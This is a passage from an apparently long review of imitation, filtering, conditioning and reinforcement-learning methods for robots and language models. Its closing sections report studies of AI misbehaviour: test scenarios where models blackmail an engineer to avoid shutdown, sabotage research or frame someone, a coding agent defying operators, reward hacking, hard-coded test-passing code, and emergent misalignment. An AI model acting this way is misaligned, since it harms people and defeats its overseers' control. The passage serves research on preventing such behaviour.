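| The same 10,000 runs without training on harmful steps in either group | 29.4% |

Adding the failed runs without labels made the model worse, so the gain from step-level filtering did not come just from more data. Step-level filtering improved on training with successful runs alone by only 1.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3.

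Training on the failed runs alone produced most of the improvement over the original model. Much of what the student learned was probably how to use the tools and work through a problem, which failed runs also demonstrate. Filtering by outcome matters less when even the demonstrator's failed runs are much better than the learner's own attempts.

The critic was also unreliable. On 444 human-labelled steps, it flagged only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it flagged were not harmful. This may explain why also applying it to successful runs reduced the score. Most steps in those runs had presumably helped, so a wrong label was more likely to remove something useful. A better critic might gain more from the same runs, but Slinko and colleagues did not compare critics.

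### Learning from wrong answers

Step-level filtering keeps the good parts of failed runs, but the model still learns nothing from the bad parts. Giving a step a weight of 0 removes it from training, so an action that always failed has the same effect on the model as one that nobody tried.

A negative weight would make the model less likely to repeat a failure. But with a weight of −1, the loss falls without limit as the action's probability approaches zero, and training can damage the rest of the model. Reinforcement learning on fresh samples largely avoids this problem because an action that becomes unlikely rarely appears in the data.

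Another option is to clone the failures separately and compare the two clones. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* by Hamdan and Yuret (2025) fine-tunes one copy of a model on questions with right answers and another on the same questions with wrong answers. Given a new multiple-choice question, the combined system scores each option as

score = log p(option | question, right-answer model) − log p(option | question, wrong-answer model)

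If a return of at least 1 counts as success in the hundred decisions, the clone of the successes chooses safe 80% of the time and gamble 20%, while the clone of the failures chooses habit 93% of the time and gamble 7%. Dividing each action's probability under the first clone by its probability under the second gives 0 for habit, 3 for gamble and infinity for safe. Picking the action with the highest ratio therefore means choosing safe every time, which gives a return of 1, compared with 0.60 for filtering.

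This works because a popular action has a high probability in both clones, so the demonstrators' preferences cancel in the ratio. By Bayes' rule, the ratio for each action is its odds of success multiplied by a number that is the same for all actions. Including the failures adds information about how often each action fails, which filtering discards. The ratio still ignores the size of a loss, so an action that usually wins 2 but occasionally loses 1,000 could get a high score.

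Hamdan and Yuret found large gains on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions:

| Model | Original | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63.7% | 64.1% | 80.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |

For Mistral-7B, doubling the wrong answers from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 percentage points, while doubling the right answers added less than one on average. The system did about as well when the researchers replaced the right-answer model with the original model. Plausible wrong answers helped most. After training on right answers alone, the model still gave plausible mistakes a fairly high probability, and the wrong-answer model identified them well.

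A few hundred wrong answers can't teach much science, so Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the original model already had the knowledge. Some of the gain may come from correcting for wording that a language model rates as likely after any question, since even wrong answers from an unrelated test raised accuracy to about 70%. The wrong-answer model may also have learned how the test's wrong options are typically written. The method is hard to use for writing text because it scores complete options instead of producing them.

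Reinforcement learning can use failures directly when the model writes its own answers. Some researchers have reported that training only on wrong answers works about as well as training on both right and wrong ones. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this claim on mathematics and logic tasks, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They found that training on failures alone helps mainly when the model is already good at the task, measured by how often at least one of several attempts was right. It brought little improvement on unfamiliar tasks, although ordinary reinforcement learning still worked. With correct rewards for both successes and failures, Qwen's score on a set of logic puzzles rose from 1.5% to 42.6%.

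This might happen because removing a wrong answer adds little probability to a right answer that the model rarely gives. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer 40% of the time, and training removes it without changing the relative probabilities of the others. If the right answer had a probability of 40%, it rises to 67%. If it had a probability of 0.1%, it rises only to 0.17%, and training must remove many more wrong answers before the model is often right.

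## Which method works best when they are compared directly?

No method has won in all the direct comparisons, which researchers have run on simulated robots, Atari games, small language models and a few real robots. A filtered clone and a conditioned model have the same ideal policy if the operator requests exactly what the filter accepts, but trained networks fall short of that ideal by different amounts, so only experiments can show which method works better.

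### The Decision Transformer's first results

Chen and colleagues compared the Decision Transformer with competing methods in 2021. Their results are now mainly of historical interest, but later comparisons still use the same tests.

The main test was D4RL, a collection of recordings from simulated robots. Each of three walking robots had three datasets. One contained runs from a mediocre policy that scored about a third as well as an expert, one contained the practice runs of an agent training to reach that level, and one combined the mediocre policy's runs with an expert's. On a scale where an expert scores 100, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, the value-based method Conservative Q-Learning 63.9, plain cloning 46.4 and advantage-weighted regression 34.3.

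The researchers trained the Decision Transformer and the clones themselves but took the other scores from earlier papers, so differences in tuning may have affected the ranking. The score for advantage-weighted regression is especially doubtful. At a high temperature, the method becomes plain cloning, so a well-tuned version should not do much worse than cloning.

Chen and colleagues also tried cloning only the steps from the runs with the highest returns. On eight datasets without the expert runs, cloning the top 10% averaged 56.7, compared with 39.5 for cloning everything. They report an average of 56.1 for the Decision Transformer, although its eight individual scores average 54.9. They call this filtering unrealistic because choosing the best percentage requires test runs in the environment. But Emmons and colleagues found that choosing a target return can require test runs too.

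The filter did much worse on Atari games, where the researchers used only 1% of a large set of recordings, or 500,000 steps per game. A score of 100 matches a professional player:

| Game | Decision Transformer | Cloning the top 10% | Cloning everything | Conservative Q-Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 28.5 | 138.9 | 211.1 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 6.6 | 17.3 | 104.2 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 85.2 | 111.9 |
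| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

Cloning only the top tenth of the data was worse than cloning all of it on all four games, probably because it left only 50,000 steps to learn from. The Decision Transformer trained on all the steps, and Chen and colleagues suggest that even dissimilar runs helped it generalise. Its lead on Breakout is uncertain because its score varied by about 98 points across three training runs.

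The value-based method did poorly when rewards came late. When the researchers moved all of a run's reward to its last step, the method's scores on the three datasets for the hopping robot fell from 111, 58 and 49 to 9, 5 and 2. The Decision Transformer lost at most 7 points. A value-based method has to pass information about a late reward back through its estimates for all the earlier steps, while a return label carries it to every step at once. Filtering has the same advantage. On the Key-to-Door task, a clone trained on the successful runs reached the door in 95.1% of attempts. The Decision Transformer did about as well, while the value-based method succeeded in 13.3%.

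### A simple filter against the Decision Transformer

A 2024 comparison by Bhargava and colleagues favoured the Decision Transformer when rewards are sparse, but it did not include a filter. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) repeated the comparison with one in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*. For the nine D4RL datasets, they moved all the reward to the end of each run and kept the top 10% of runs. For two simulated robot-arm tasks, lifting a cube and putting a can in a container, they kept only the successful runs, which made up less than a fifth of the recordings.

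| Method | Walking robots (score) | Robot arm (success rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 38.7 | 45% |
| Conservative Q-Learning | 40.8 | 30% |
| Decision Transformer | 75.4 | 86% |
| Filtered cloning | 78.2 | 89% |
| Decision Transformer trained on the filtered data | 72.9 | 91% |

Filtered cloning beat the Decision Transformer on seven of the nine D4RL datasets, with half the parameters and a third of the training time. Its average lead was small compared with the variation between training runs, and most of the lead came from the practice-run datasets, where filtered cloning scored 69.4 and the Decision Transformer 58.8.

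Omori and colleagues argue that when the reward comes only at the end, the return label does little more than mark each run as good or bad. A conditioned model should then learn roughly the same policy as a filtered clone. The last row of the table shows how the Decision Transformer scored without the poor runs. Its score fell slightly on the walking robots and rose slightly on the arm tasks, so it is unclear whether the poor runs help.

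The amount of data can't fully explain why filtering worked here and failed on Atari, since some of the filtered robot datasets had fewer steps than the filtered Atari data. The type of input probably matters too, because the robot policies received a short list of joint positions and speeds, while the Atari policies had to learn from images, which usually takes more examples.

Omori and colleagues did not test tasks with frequent rewards. According to their summary, Bhargava and colleagues found that Conservative Q-Learning beat the Decision Transformer on the original D4RL rewards but lost to it on the robot-arm tasks with frequent rewards. The first result is the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found.

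### Language models trained on scored text

The broadest comparison of the methods on language models is Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained models from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens of text, using a program to score each sentence or line of code. The three tasks were to avoid toxic language, to avoid personal information such as email addresses, and to write Python code that follows PEP8, the standard style guide. They compared ordinary next-token prediction with five ways of using the scores:

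- **Conditional training** puts a marker for "good" or "bad" before each sentence or line. The user starts the model with the "good" marker.
- **Filtering** drops documents with a low average score and repeats the remaining ones to keep the amount of training equal.
- **Unlikelihood training** lowers the probability of each token in a bad sentence. Its penalty is −log(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. This approaches zero as p does, so it avoids the unlimited fall in the loss that a negative weight causes.
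- **Reward-weighted regression** multiplies each sentence's loss by the exponential of its score divided by a temperature.
- **Advantage-weighted regression** first subtracts a prediction of the score.

Conditional training gave the best overall trade-off between avoiding unwanted text and keeping general ability. The average toxicity score a classifier gave the model's text was 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with conditional training. Conditional training also produced the least personal information, and only filtering did better on code style.

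Korbak and colleagues estimated general ability mainly by how closely a model's predictions matched those of GPT-3, a much larger model. By this measure, filtering reduced ability more than any other method on the personal-information and code tasks. The two weighted methods also reduced ability a lot, though they reduced unwanted text only slightly. Unlikelihood training worked well against toxicity but much less well on the other two tasks.

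Results on tests of specific skills were similar for ordinary text. Conditional training was slightly better than ordinary training at predicting the last word of a passage. On a set of language-understanding tasks, it came closer to ordinary training than the other methods that used the scores. But on programming problems, every method that used the scores was less accurate than ordinary training, except that filtering matched it when the model had 100 attempts. Filtering and both weighted methods did at least as well as conditional training on these problems.

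The researchers then had another language model search for prompts that would produce unwanted text. After ten rounds, conditional training still scored up to ten times better than ordinary training on toxicity and personal information. But all the models' scores were still getting worse, so a longer search would probably have found more failures.

Using the labels throughout training also worked better than adding them late. On personal information, conditional training from the start scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 when the labels covered only the last half of training and 0.0023 for only the last tenth. The models with late labels received less feedback in total, so their worse scores could be due to the timing of the feedback, the amount, or both.

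The experiment's design favoured conditional training, which used a label for each sentence. The filter kept or rejected whole documents, so it also lost the harmless sentences in rejected ones. Korbak and colleagues found that conditional training itself worked much better with sentence labels than with document labels. A filter that skipped only the bad sentences might therefore have preserved more of the model's ability.

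The weighting was also mild. In the toxicity task, scores ran from −1 for a certainly toxic sentence to 0 for a harmless one, and the chosen temperature was 1. Even the most toxic sentence therefore had e⁻¹, or 37%, of the weight of a harmless one, so the training was close to plain imitation. The researchers chose the temperature by balancing unwanted text against general ability, so a lower temperature may have reduced general ability too much.

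The models had only 124 million parameters. The programs that labelled the training text also scored the results, so a model could improve its score by exploiting their mistakes. The scores depended only on the text, not on chance, so the experiment can't show how these methods would compare when a good sentence sometimes leads to a bad outcome.

### Conditioning a robot on its advantage

The most direct comparison on a real robot is in *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the company Physical Intelligence. The researchers used the same recordings to train policies by conditioning on the advantage, by advantage-weighted regression, and by a version of PPO, a common policy-gradient method. They calculated the advantages from a separate network's estimates of how many steps remained until the task was done.

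The robot had to take T-shirts and shorts from a basket and fold them. It completed by far the most items per hour when trained with conditioning. With advantage-weighted regression, it succeeded reasonably often but moved more slowly. PPO performed poorly, and the researchers had to restrict its updates tightly to keep training stable.

Amin and colleagues point out that weighting gives many recorded actions very little influence, while a conditioned model learns from all of them. PPO needs the probability of each action, which is hard to compute for the type of network that generates this robot's movements.

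The comparison covers a single task, and the policies started from different models. The conditioned policy's model had already learned from advantage labels in pretraining, which may have helped it, while the weighted policy's model had not. The other methods may have benefited from the recordings, which came from earlier rounds of the conditioned policy and were probably better than what those methods would have collected themselves.

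The full system performed well outside the laboratory. It made espresso for 13 hours without a break and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. It succeeded in more than 90% of trials on every task except folding varied laundry. For that task, the researchers measured success on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items.

These results don't isolate the effect of conditioning, since the robots also gained new recordings and, on some tasks, human corrections. The T-shirt task gives cleaner evidence because the robots practised it without corrections. After two rounds of 300 attempts each, they completed 50% more items per hour. In a stricter test, also without corrections, a shirt counted as folded only if its collar faced up. The robot often failed at first but succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts.

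People still had to judge each attempt and reset the scene. More practice also did not always help immediately. The box assembly rate dropped after the first round and doubled only after the second.

### How much the label matters

The gains from conditioning depend on accurate labels and on a network that responds to them. In *ALIGN*, Wang and colleagues tested these requirements separately. All the policies in the table except the first trained on the full mix of 100 ordinary recordings and 100 with retries:

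| Training | Stacking bowls | Hanging keys |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the 100 ordinary recordings | 46.7% | 6.7% |
| Cloning all 200 | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| Labels in the style of π∗0.6, as text in the prompt | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| Labels from ALIGN's classifier, as text in the prompt | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| Labels from ALIGN's classifier, in every layer of the movement network | 90.0% | 56.7% |

Plain cloning gained almost nothing from the recordings with retries, because it copied the mistakes along with the recoveries. Adding the new labels made the same recordings much more useful. Sending the same labels straight to the part of the network that generates movements improved the results further.

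The evidence for better labels is weaker on the key task. The researchers measured label quality by F1, which combines the share of positive labels that were right with the share of good frames the classifier found. F1 rose from 82.5% to 87.5% on bowls, but only from 88.5% to 89.9% on keys. That gain may be too small to explain why the robot hung up 12 keys in 30 attempts instead of 8. With 30 attempts, a success rate of 57% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 39% to 73%, so many of the differences in the table are uncertain.

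More detailed labels did not help. When Wang and colleagues added a "neutral" label between positive and negative, the best design's success rate fell to 86.7% on bowls and 33.3% on keys.

Wang and colleagues could have used the same classifier to filter the data, keeping the recoveries and dropping the mistakes. They acknowledge this, but their main comparison does not include a policy trained on filtered data, so it shows that conditioning beats plain cloning, not that it beats filtering.

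### Rejection sampling against reinforcement learning

For language models that learn from their own answers, the main alternative to filtering is reinforcement learning. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared rejection-sampling fine-tuning with GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with about 4 billion parameters, using the same problems and checker for both. A typical problem might ask the model to take the even numbers from 10 to 90, replace each with the sum of its digits, and give the largest result.

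For rejection sampling, the original model wrote 192 answers to each problem. GRPO instead had the current model write eight answers at a time. It gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of the eight answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If seven are right, each right answer gets about +0.4 and the wrong one about −2.6. If all eight get the same reward, the advantages are zero and the group has no effect. GRPO therefore uses failures as well as successes, and gives a success more weight when successes are rare.

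Chaudhry used a set of easy problems, a set of mixed difficulty, and the 73 problems from the mixed set that the original model solved only some of the time. The original model solved 67.3% of the 300 test problems.

| Training problems | Rejection sampling | GRPO | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 |
| 100 mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 |
| 73 sometimes solved | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 |

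Poor tuning of rejection sampling is unlikely to explain the gap, since Chaudhry tried nine configurations of it on each set of problems and only one of GRPO. Both methods also drew the same total number of answers on the easy and mixed sets. GRPO's answers were longer and more often hit the length limit, which counted as a failure. GRPO still led by at least 6 points when Chaudhry assumed that every cut-off answer from rejection sampling would have been right and every one from GRPO wrong.

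Most of GRPO's improvement came from hard problems. The model trained with GRPO on the mixed set solved 58% of the hard test problems, compared with 29% for the original model, while rejection sampling brought no clear improvement on them. Hard problems made up a third of the mixed set but only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers came from them. Limiting the number of answers per problem might have narrowed the gap, but Chaudhry did not test this.

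Drawing new answers from the improved model helped somewhat. Three rounds of rejection sampling on the 73 problems raised accuracy from 66.9% to 70.1%, closing about 30% of the gap to GRPO. The 30% figure is rough because running the same model on a different machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points.

GRPO made the model more reliable without increasing the range of problems it could solve. The original model answered 98% of the first 100 test problems correctly at least once in 64 attempts, slightly more than the models trained with GRPO. Kruszewski and colleagues found a similar pattern in Lean proofs.

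Two 2025 studies that Chaudhry cites, by Xiong and colleagues and by Samineni and colleagues, found that filtered training performed about as well as GRPO. In both, the model wrote new answers at every step, and Xiong and colleagues used about 860,000 problems, compared with Chaudhry's 100. These findings are consistent with Chaudhry's if filtering needs a steady supply of new answers or a wide range of problems. Chaudhry's results are therefore evidence against filtering a single batch of answers from the original model, but they don't show whether filtering at every step would match GRPO.

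### The methods side by side

The table includes value-based methods and GRPO for comparison. "Labels" means rewards, scores or marks of success.

| Method | What it needs | Does it use failures? | How it handles luck | Where it has done best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | Recorded actions | Yes, it copies them | Ignores outcomes, so luck has no effect | Data from experts |
| Conditioning on a return or score | Labels and a good target, which may take test runs to find | Yes, as examples of poor outcomes | Can select lucky runs unless the labels are averages | Some Atari games with little data; unwanted text in small language models |
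| Conditioning on the advantage | Labels and a value estimate; π∗0.6 also used fresh runs | Yes, as examples of negative advantage | Depends on how well the estimate averages over chance | Folding laundry and other tasks on real robots |
| Reward-weighted regression | Positive rewards; fresh runs for repeated improvement | Only with a low weight | Linear weights are safe, exponential weights favour lucky runs | None of these comparisons |
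| Advantage-weighted regression | Labels and a value estimate | Only with a low weight | Favours lucky runs unless it uses expected returns | Beat reward-weighted regression on a hopping robot |
| Filtering recorded data | Labels and a threshold | No | Keeps lucky successes | Simulated robots with sparse rewards; code style |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | A checker and fresh answers | No | Keeps answers that are right by accident | About equal to GRPO in two studies with constant resampling |
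| Value-based methods | Labels and a value estimate | Yes | Average over good and bad luck | Gambling tasks; some tasks with frequent rewards |
| GRPO | A checker and fresh answers throughout training | Yes, it makes them less likely | Averages over many fresh attempts | Counting problems with little training data |

There is too little evidence to rank conditioning against filtering. Chen and colleagues found that conditioning did better on Atari games, while Omori and colleagues found that filtering did slightly better on simulated robots. Korbak and colleagues gave one method more detailed labels than the other, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. A fair test on a language model would label each sentence once and use those labels to train two copies, one that sees the labels as markers in the text and one that skips the sentences labeled bad. It would also need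 a model much larger than 124 million parameters, which may be too small to represent good and bad text separately.

Weighting did poorly in all three comparisons that included it, but each time the researchers were mainly interested in another method. Weighting's results depend heavily on the temperature and the value estimate, so these comparisons don't show how well it could do with careful tuning.

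The methods could rank very differently on tasks where luck affects the outcome. Most of these tests used simulators with little randomness or programs that always give the same text the same score. Return conditioning did far worse than the value-based method on Paster and colleagues' gambling task, which involved chance. Nobody has compared conditioning, weighting and filtering on a language model whose good decisions often turn out badly, such as one that negotiates with people or gives medical advice.

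## Does training on accounts of misbehaviour teach it, and do labels help?

Training text includes many accounts of people and machines behaving badly, such as crime reports and novels about computers that turn on their crews. Since the action term in the loss does not depend on what happens afterwards, a story in which an AI lies and is shut down should teach lying about as well as one in which the lie goes unpunished. Researchers have tested part of this prediction by changing the behaviour that training documents describe. They have also tested whether text placed before bad behaviour, such as a warning label or an instruction, changes what a model learns from it.

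### Warnings that come true

The researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), warned in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that training models on text about dangerous AI might help make them dangerous. On this view, a model that trains on blog posts predicting that powerful models will have bad goals becomes more likely to adopt bad goals. Turner proposed measuring the effect in existing models, then comparing remedies on small models, and then having an AI company try them at scale.

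One commenter, Raemon, expected a highly capable AI to discover deception by itself, and thought people would need AI that understands such failures to help align its successors. TurnTrout replied that the worry is that training on text in which AIs deceive people might strengthen a model's tendency to deceive, not that the model would know about deception.

Another commenter, Bronson Schoen, questioned whether fiction about AI was to blame. One of TurnTrout's examples identifies the training passages that most influenced a model's stated preference to keep running. The most influential was a script about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but the second was a story about an exhausted man facing a snake. A model could therefore pick up self-preservation from stories about people.

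*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests filtering accounts of misbehaviour out of the training data, but warns that this could make models less useful for alignment research. TurnTrout added a disclaimer that the intervention should be made in AI training, and that pessimists should keep sharing their opinions.

### Training models on good and bad AI behaviour

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test of this idea. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the training text about AI.

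Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation an AI is in and offers two actions, one of which is misaligned, meaning that it serves the AI's own ends against the wishes of its developers. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The misalignment score is the share of questions on which the model picks the misaligned action.

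For 2,671 of these questions, other language models then wrote thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations. In one set the AI takes the aligned action, in the other it takes the misaligned one, and both sets explain why it avoided the alternative. The documents imitate research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and other kinds of writing. Each set made up about 1% of one model's training text. The models wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions, so the researchers could use those questions to check whether the effects carried over.

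They also trained a model on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. All the models then went through the same post-training, in which they imitated 2.15 million conversations and learned from pairs of better and worse answers. For the second column of scores, the models had a prompt describing them as helpful, honest and harmless.

| Change to the training text | Misalignment score before post-training | Score after post-training |
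|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Aligned behaviour added throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Aligned behaviour added only at the end | 1% | 9% |
| Misaligned behaviour added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Misaligned behaviour added only at the end | 74% | 43% |

Documents about aligned behaviour had a large effect that persisted after post-training. They also lowered the score on the questions without documents from 40% to 6%. Removing text about AI helped much less than adding good examples.

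The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model that guesses at random scores 50%, so a rise from 45% to 51% doesn't show that the model came to prefer misaligned actions. On the questions without documents, the score stayed at 40%. The clearest harm came when the researchers added the documents in a short extra stage at the end, with the documents making up half the text. That model chose the misaligned action far more often than chance, and after post-training it still did so more often than the unchanged model.

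The model trained on bad examples throughout saw about ten times as many, but ended up less misaligned than the unchanged model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. They cannot clearly explain several of these changes over the course of training, and had the resources to train each model only once.

The documents closely resembled the test questions, which may explain much of their effect. When the researchers used stories with virtuous AI characters, the scores improved much less. Tice and colleagues suggest this may be because stories spend many words on plot and scenery, or because a small model can't apply a lesson from an everyday story to a high-stakes decision. The tests were simple multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how a model would act over a long task.

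### Does later training matter more?

The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios about misaligned AI, has replied to the complaint that such scenarios could cause the misalignment they describe. It argues that post-training shapes a model's values much more than pretraining does. Claude behaves like the assistant its developers trained it to be, and is little like the Terminator. The group expects reinforcement learning on hard problems to matter more as companies spend more on it, and thinks this could teach power-seeking even without fictional examples. It cites a coding agent that kept looking for ways to edit a file after its operators had told it not to and blocked its access.

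The reply also discusses an Anthropic experiment on reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Researchers trained one copy of Claude on invented documents that described Claude as a frequent reward hacker, and another on invented documents that described it as never reward hacking. The first copy hacked more, but most of the difference disappeared after post-training aimed at the model's behaviour.

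The group also argues that one more scenario adds very little to all the text ever written, and that companies can filter their data if the effect turns out to be serious. It adds that if bad stories can make a model worse, good ones should make it better. Finally, it argues that anyone about to switch on a superintelligence whose goals depend on quirks of its training text has already failed.

The results from Tice and colleagues support the point about good stories, and because the effect needed 1% of the training text, it is weak evidence against publishing a few more scenarios. But the results are also evidence that pretraining matters, since models with identical post-training still differed by 25 percentage points. The post-training included no reinforcement learning on hard problems, so the experiment doesn't show whether that would erase the difference.

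A commenter on the reply suggested that a model may fall back on the characters it learned in pretraining when it faces a situation that post-training didn't cover.

### Good actions with and without reasons

Anthropic's researchers reached a similar explanation for why, in test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, point out that most of the models' safety training consisted of conversations without tools. They think that when a model had to act by itself, it treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

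To reduce misbehaviour, the researchers generated about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faces a similar temptation and doesn't give in, then trained a model on them. This lowered the average rate of bad behaviour across three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) only from 22% to 15%.

They then generated new transcripts with an extra instruction in the prompt, for example to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. They deleted the instruction before training. The AI again resisted temptation in every transcript, but it more often discussed its ethical reasons. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set lowered it to about 1%.

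The action was the same in both datasets, so the surrounding text caused the difference in results. Cloning can explain this if the reasons come before the decision, because the model then learns to write the reasons and to act on them. But the instructions may also have changed other things about the transcripts, such as their tone.

A smaller dataset did just as well, although it was very different from the tests. In its conversations, a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. The most important step in making the dataset was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%.

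Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harm.

Fiction therefore helped here but did little for Tice and colleagues. The amount of fiction can't explain the difference, since one of Anthropic's effective sets contained about 30 million tokens and the less effective ones contained hundreds of millions. Anthropic's models were more capable, and its stories often described what a character was thinking while making a decision. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of the stories mattered.

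Good results on a test can also be misleading. Training on temptations like those in the tests brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but the model still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the tests.

### The same act with a different ending

These experiments varied what the AI did or the reasons it gave. To test whether a bad ending makes a model copy an act less, researchers would have to keep the act the same and vary only what happened next. No one appears to have published such an experiment.

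The closest experiment is in *Story Imprinting* (2026), which studies how stories about people affect an AI assistant. The researchers generated conversations in which one character helps another, either with spreadsheets or through a difficult time. They then added narration without changing the dialogue. In one version, the helper's body language suggests that they enjoy spreadsheets, and in another that they dislike them. The helper never mentions these feelings and gives good advice either way. After training on 4,000 stories in which the helper seemed to dislike spreadsheets, the model Kimi-K2.6 became less likely to choose a spreadsheet task.

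Text around an act can therefore affect a model's later choices even if the act doesn't change. But the narration described the helper's feelings, and an unhappy ending might not have the same effect, though it could matter indirectly if it changed what kind of person the helper seemed to be. *Story Imprinting* found that the assistant picks up habits mostly from characters who resemble it. When polite, helpful characters responded to a certain phrase by talking about bees and dismissive ones by talking about crows, the trained assistant talked about bees.

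Another of its experiments shows that a model may need only a few examples to learn misbehaviour. In 100 of 6,000 stories, someone insults a helper, who then gives subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. The other stories contain no insults and only good advice. After training on all 6,000, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with a rude user.

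Harmful advice appeared in fewer than 2% of the stories overall, but in every story that contained an insult. The cloning loss trains a model to match how often an action occurs in a given situation, so behaviour that is rare overall can still become likely when its trigger appears.

### Marking harmful text

A label before a harmful passage puts the passage in a different context from unlabelled text. Suppose we put the word "risky" before each of the ten gambles in the hundred decisions. If the model never writes that word, it chooses habit 78% of the time and safe 22%, and earns 0.22 on average instead of 0.1. If five of the gambles lack the label, the model still gambles 5% of the time.

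Labels, like returns placed before actions, help only if something controls them when the model is in use. Otherwise, the model writes "risky" 10% of the time and then gambles. In the conditional training that Korbak and colleagues tested, the user supplies a marker for good text.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues instead use the label as a warning signal in *Safety Pretraining* (2025). They insert a marker meaning "potentially unsafe content" into harmful passages in the training text. When the model writes, a search procedure favours continuations that the model is unlikely to follow with the marker. The model's ability to recognise harmful text then helps it avoid producing any.

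The marker was part of a larger programme for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The researchers scored web text for harm from 0 to 5, filtered it, and had a language model rewrite harmful passages to add context. For example, a web page offering a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child why the picture is so painful. Other harmful text became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, or articles about ethics.

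Together, these measures reduced the success rate of attempts to get harmful output from 38.8% to 8.4%, but this drop doesn't show how much the marker contributed. The model did as well as before on standard tests, though it refused somewhat more harmless requests. Maini and colleagues also report that teaching such a marker only during fine-tuning is unreliable, because later training on harmless data can undo it.

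### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting uses an instruction as the label. Developers train the model on examples of unwanted behaviour with an added prompt that asks for that behaviour, and they leave the prompt out when the model is in use. Two groups developed the idea independently in 2025.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without any added instruction, the model learned both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", it learned to use capitals but kept answering in English. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without the instruction, the model answered new questions in Spanish about 60% of the time. When the instruction was added only to the Spanish examples, the model reliably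 answered in French.

The result with French follows from how conditioning works, because every example without the instruction was in French. The result with capitals is more surprising, because every example in that case contained the instruction, so the data did not show what the model should do without it.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model less in general. The cloning loss shows how this could work. For a single choice, the loss pushes up the recorded answer's score in proportion to 1 minus that answer's probability. If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish answer from 0.01 to 0.9, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.1. The model can already fit the data by following the instruction, so training does little to make it speak Spanish even without the instruction.

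To test this explanation, they taught a smaller model that a character named Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. The effect was weaker in a similar test with a character named Alice, who wrote in capitals.

The method also works against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts behaving badly in unrelated conversations. According to a Nature Asia summary of the research, one such model gave misaligned answers to certain unrelated questions about one time in five, while the original model never did. Some of the misaligned answers suggested that AI should enslave humans.

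Tan and colleagues greatly reduced this effect for three datasets by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts. One of the datasets contained only odd tastes in art and music, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, including writing insecure code. A similarly worded instruction that didn't mention the bad behaviour didn't have this benefit.

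In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could still learn something useful from flawed examples. They trained Qwen-2-7B on programs that passed the one test in the prompt by hard-coding its answer. When the training prompts included an instruction asking for such programs, the trained model wrote more correct solutions and fewer hard-coded ones than after ordinary training. Two of the four instructions made it better than the original model, although every training example was hard-coded. It had presumably learned to follow the format and write valid code.

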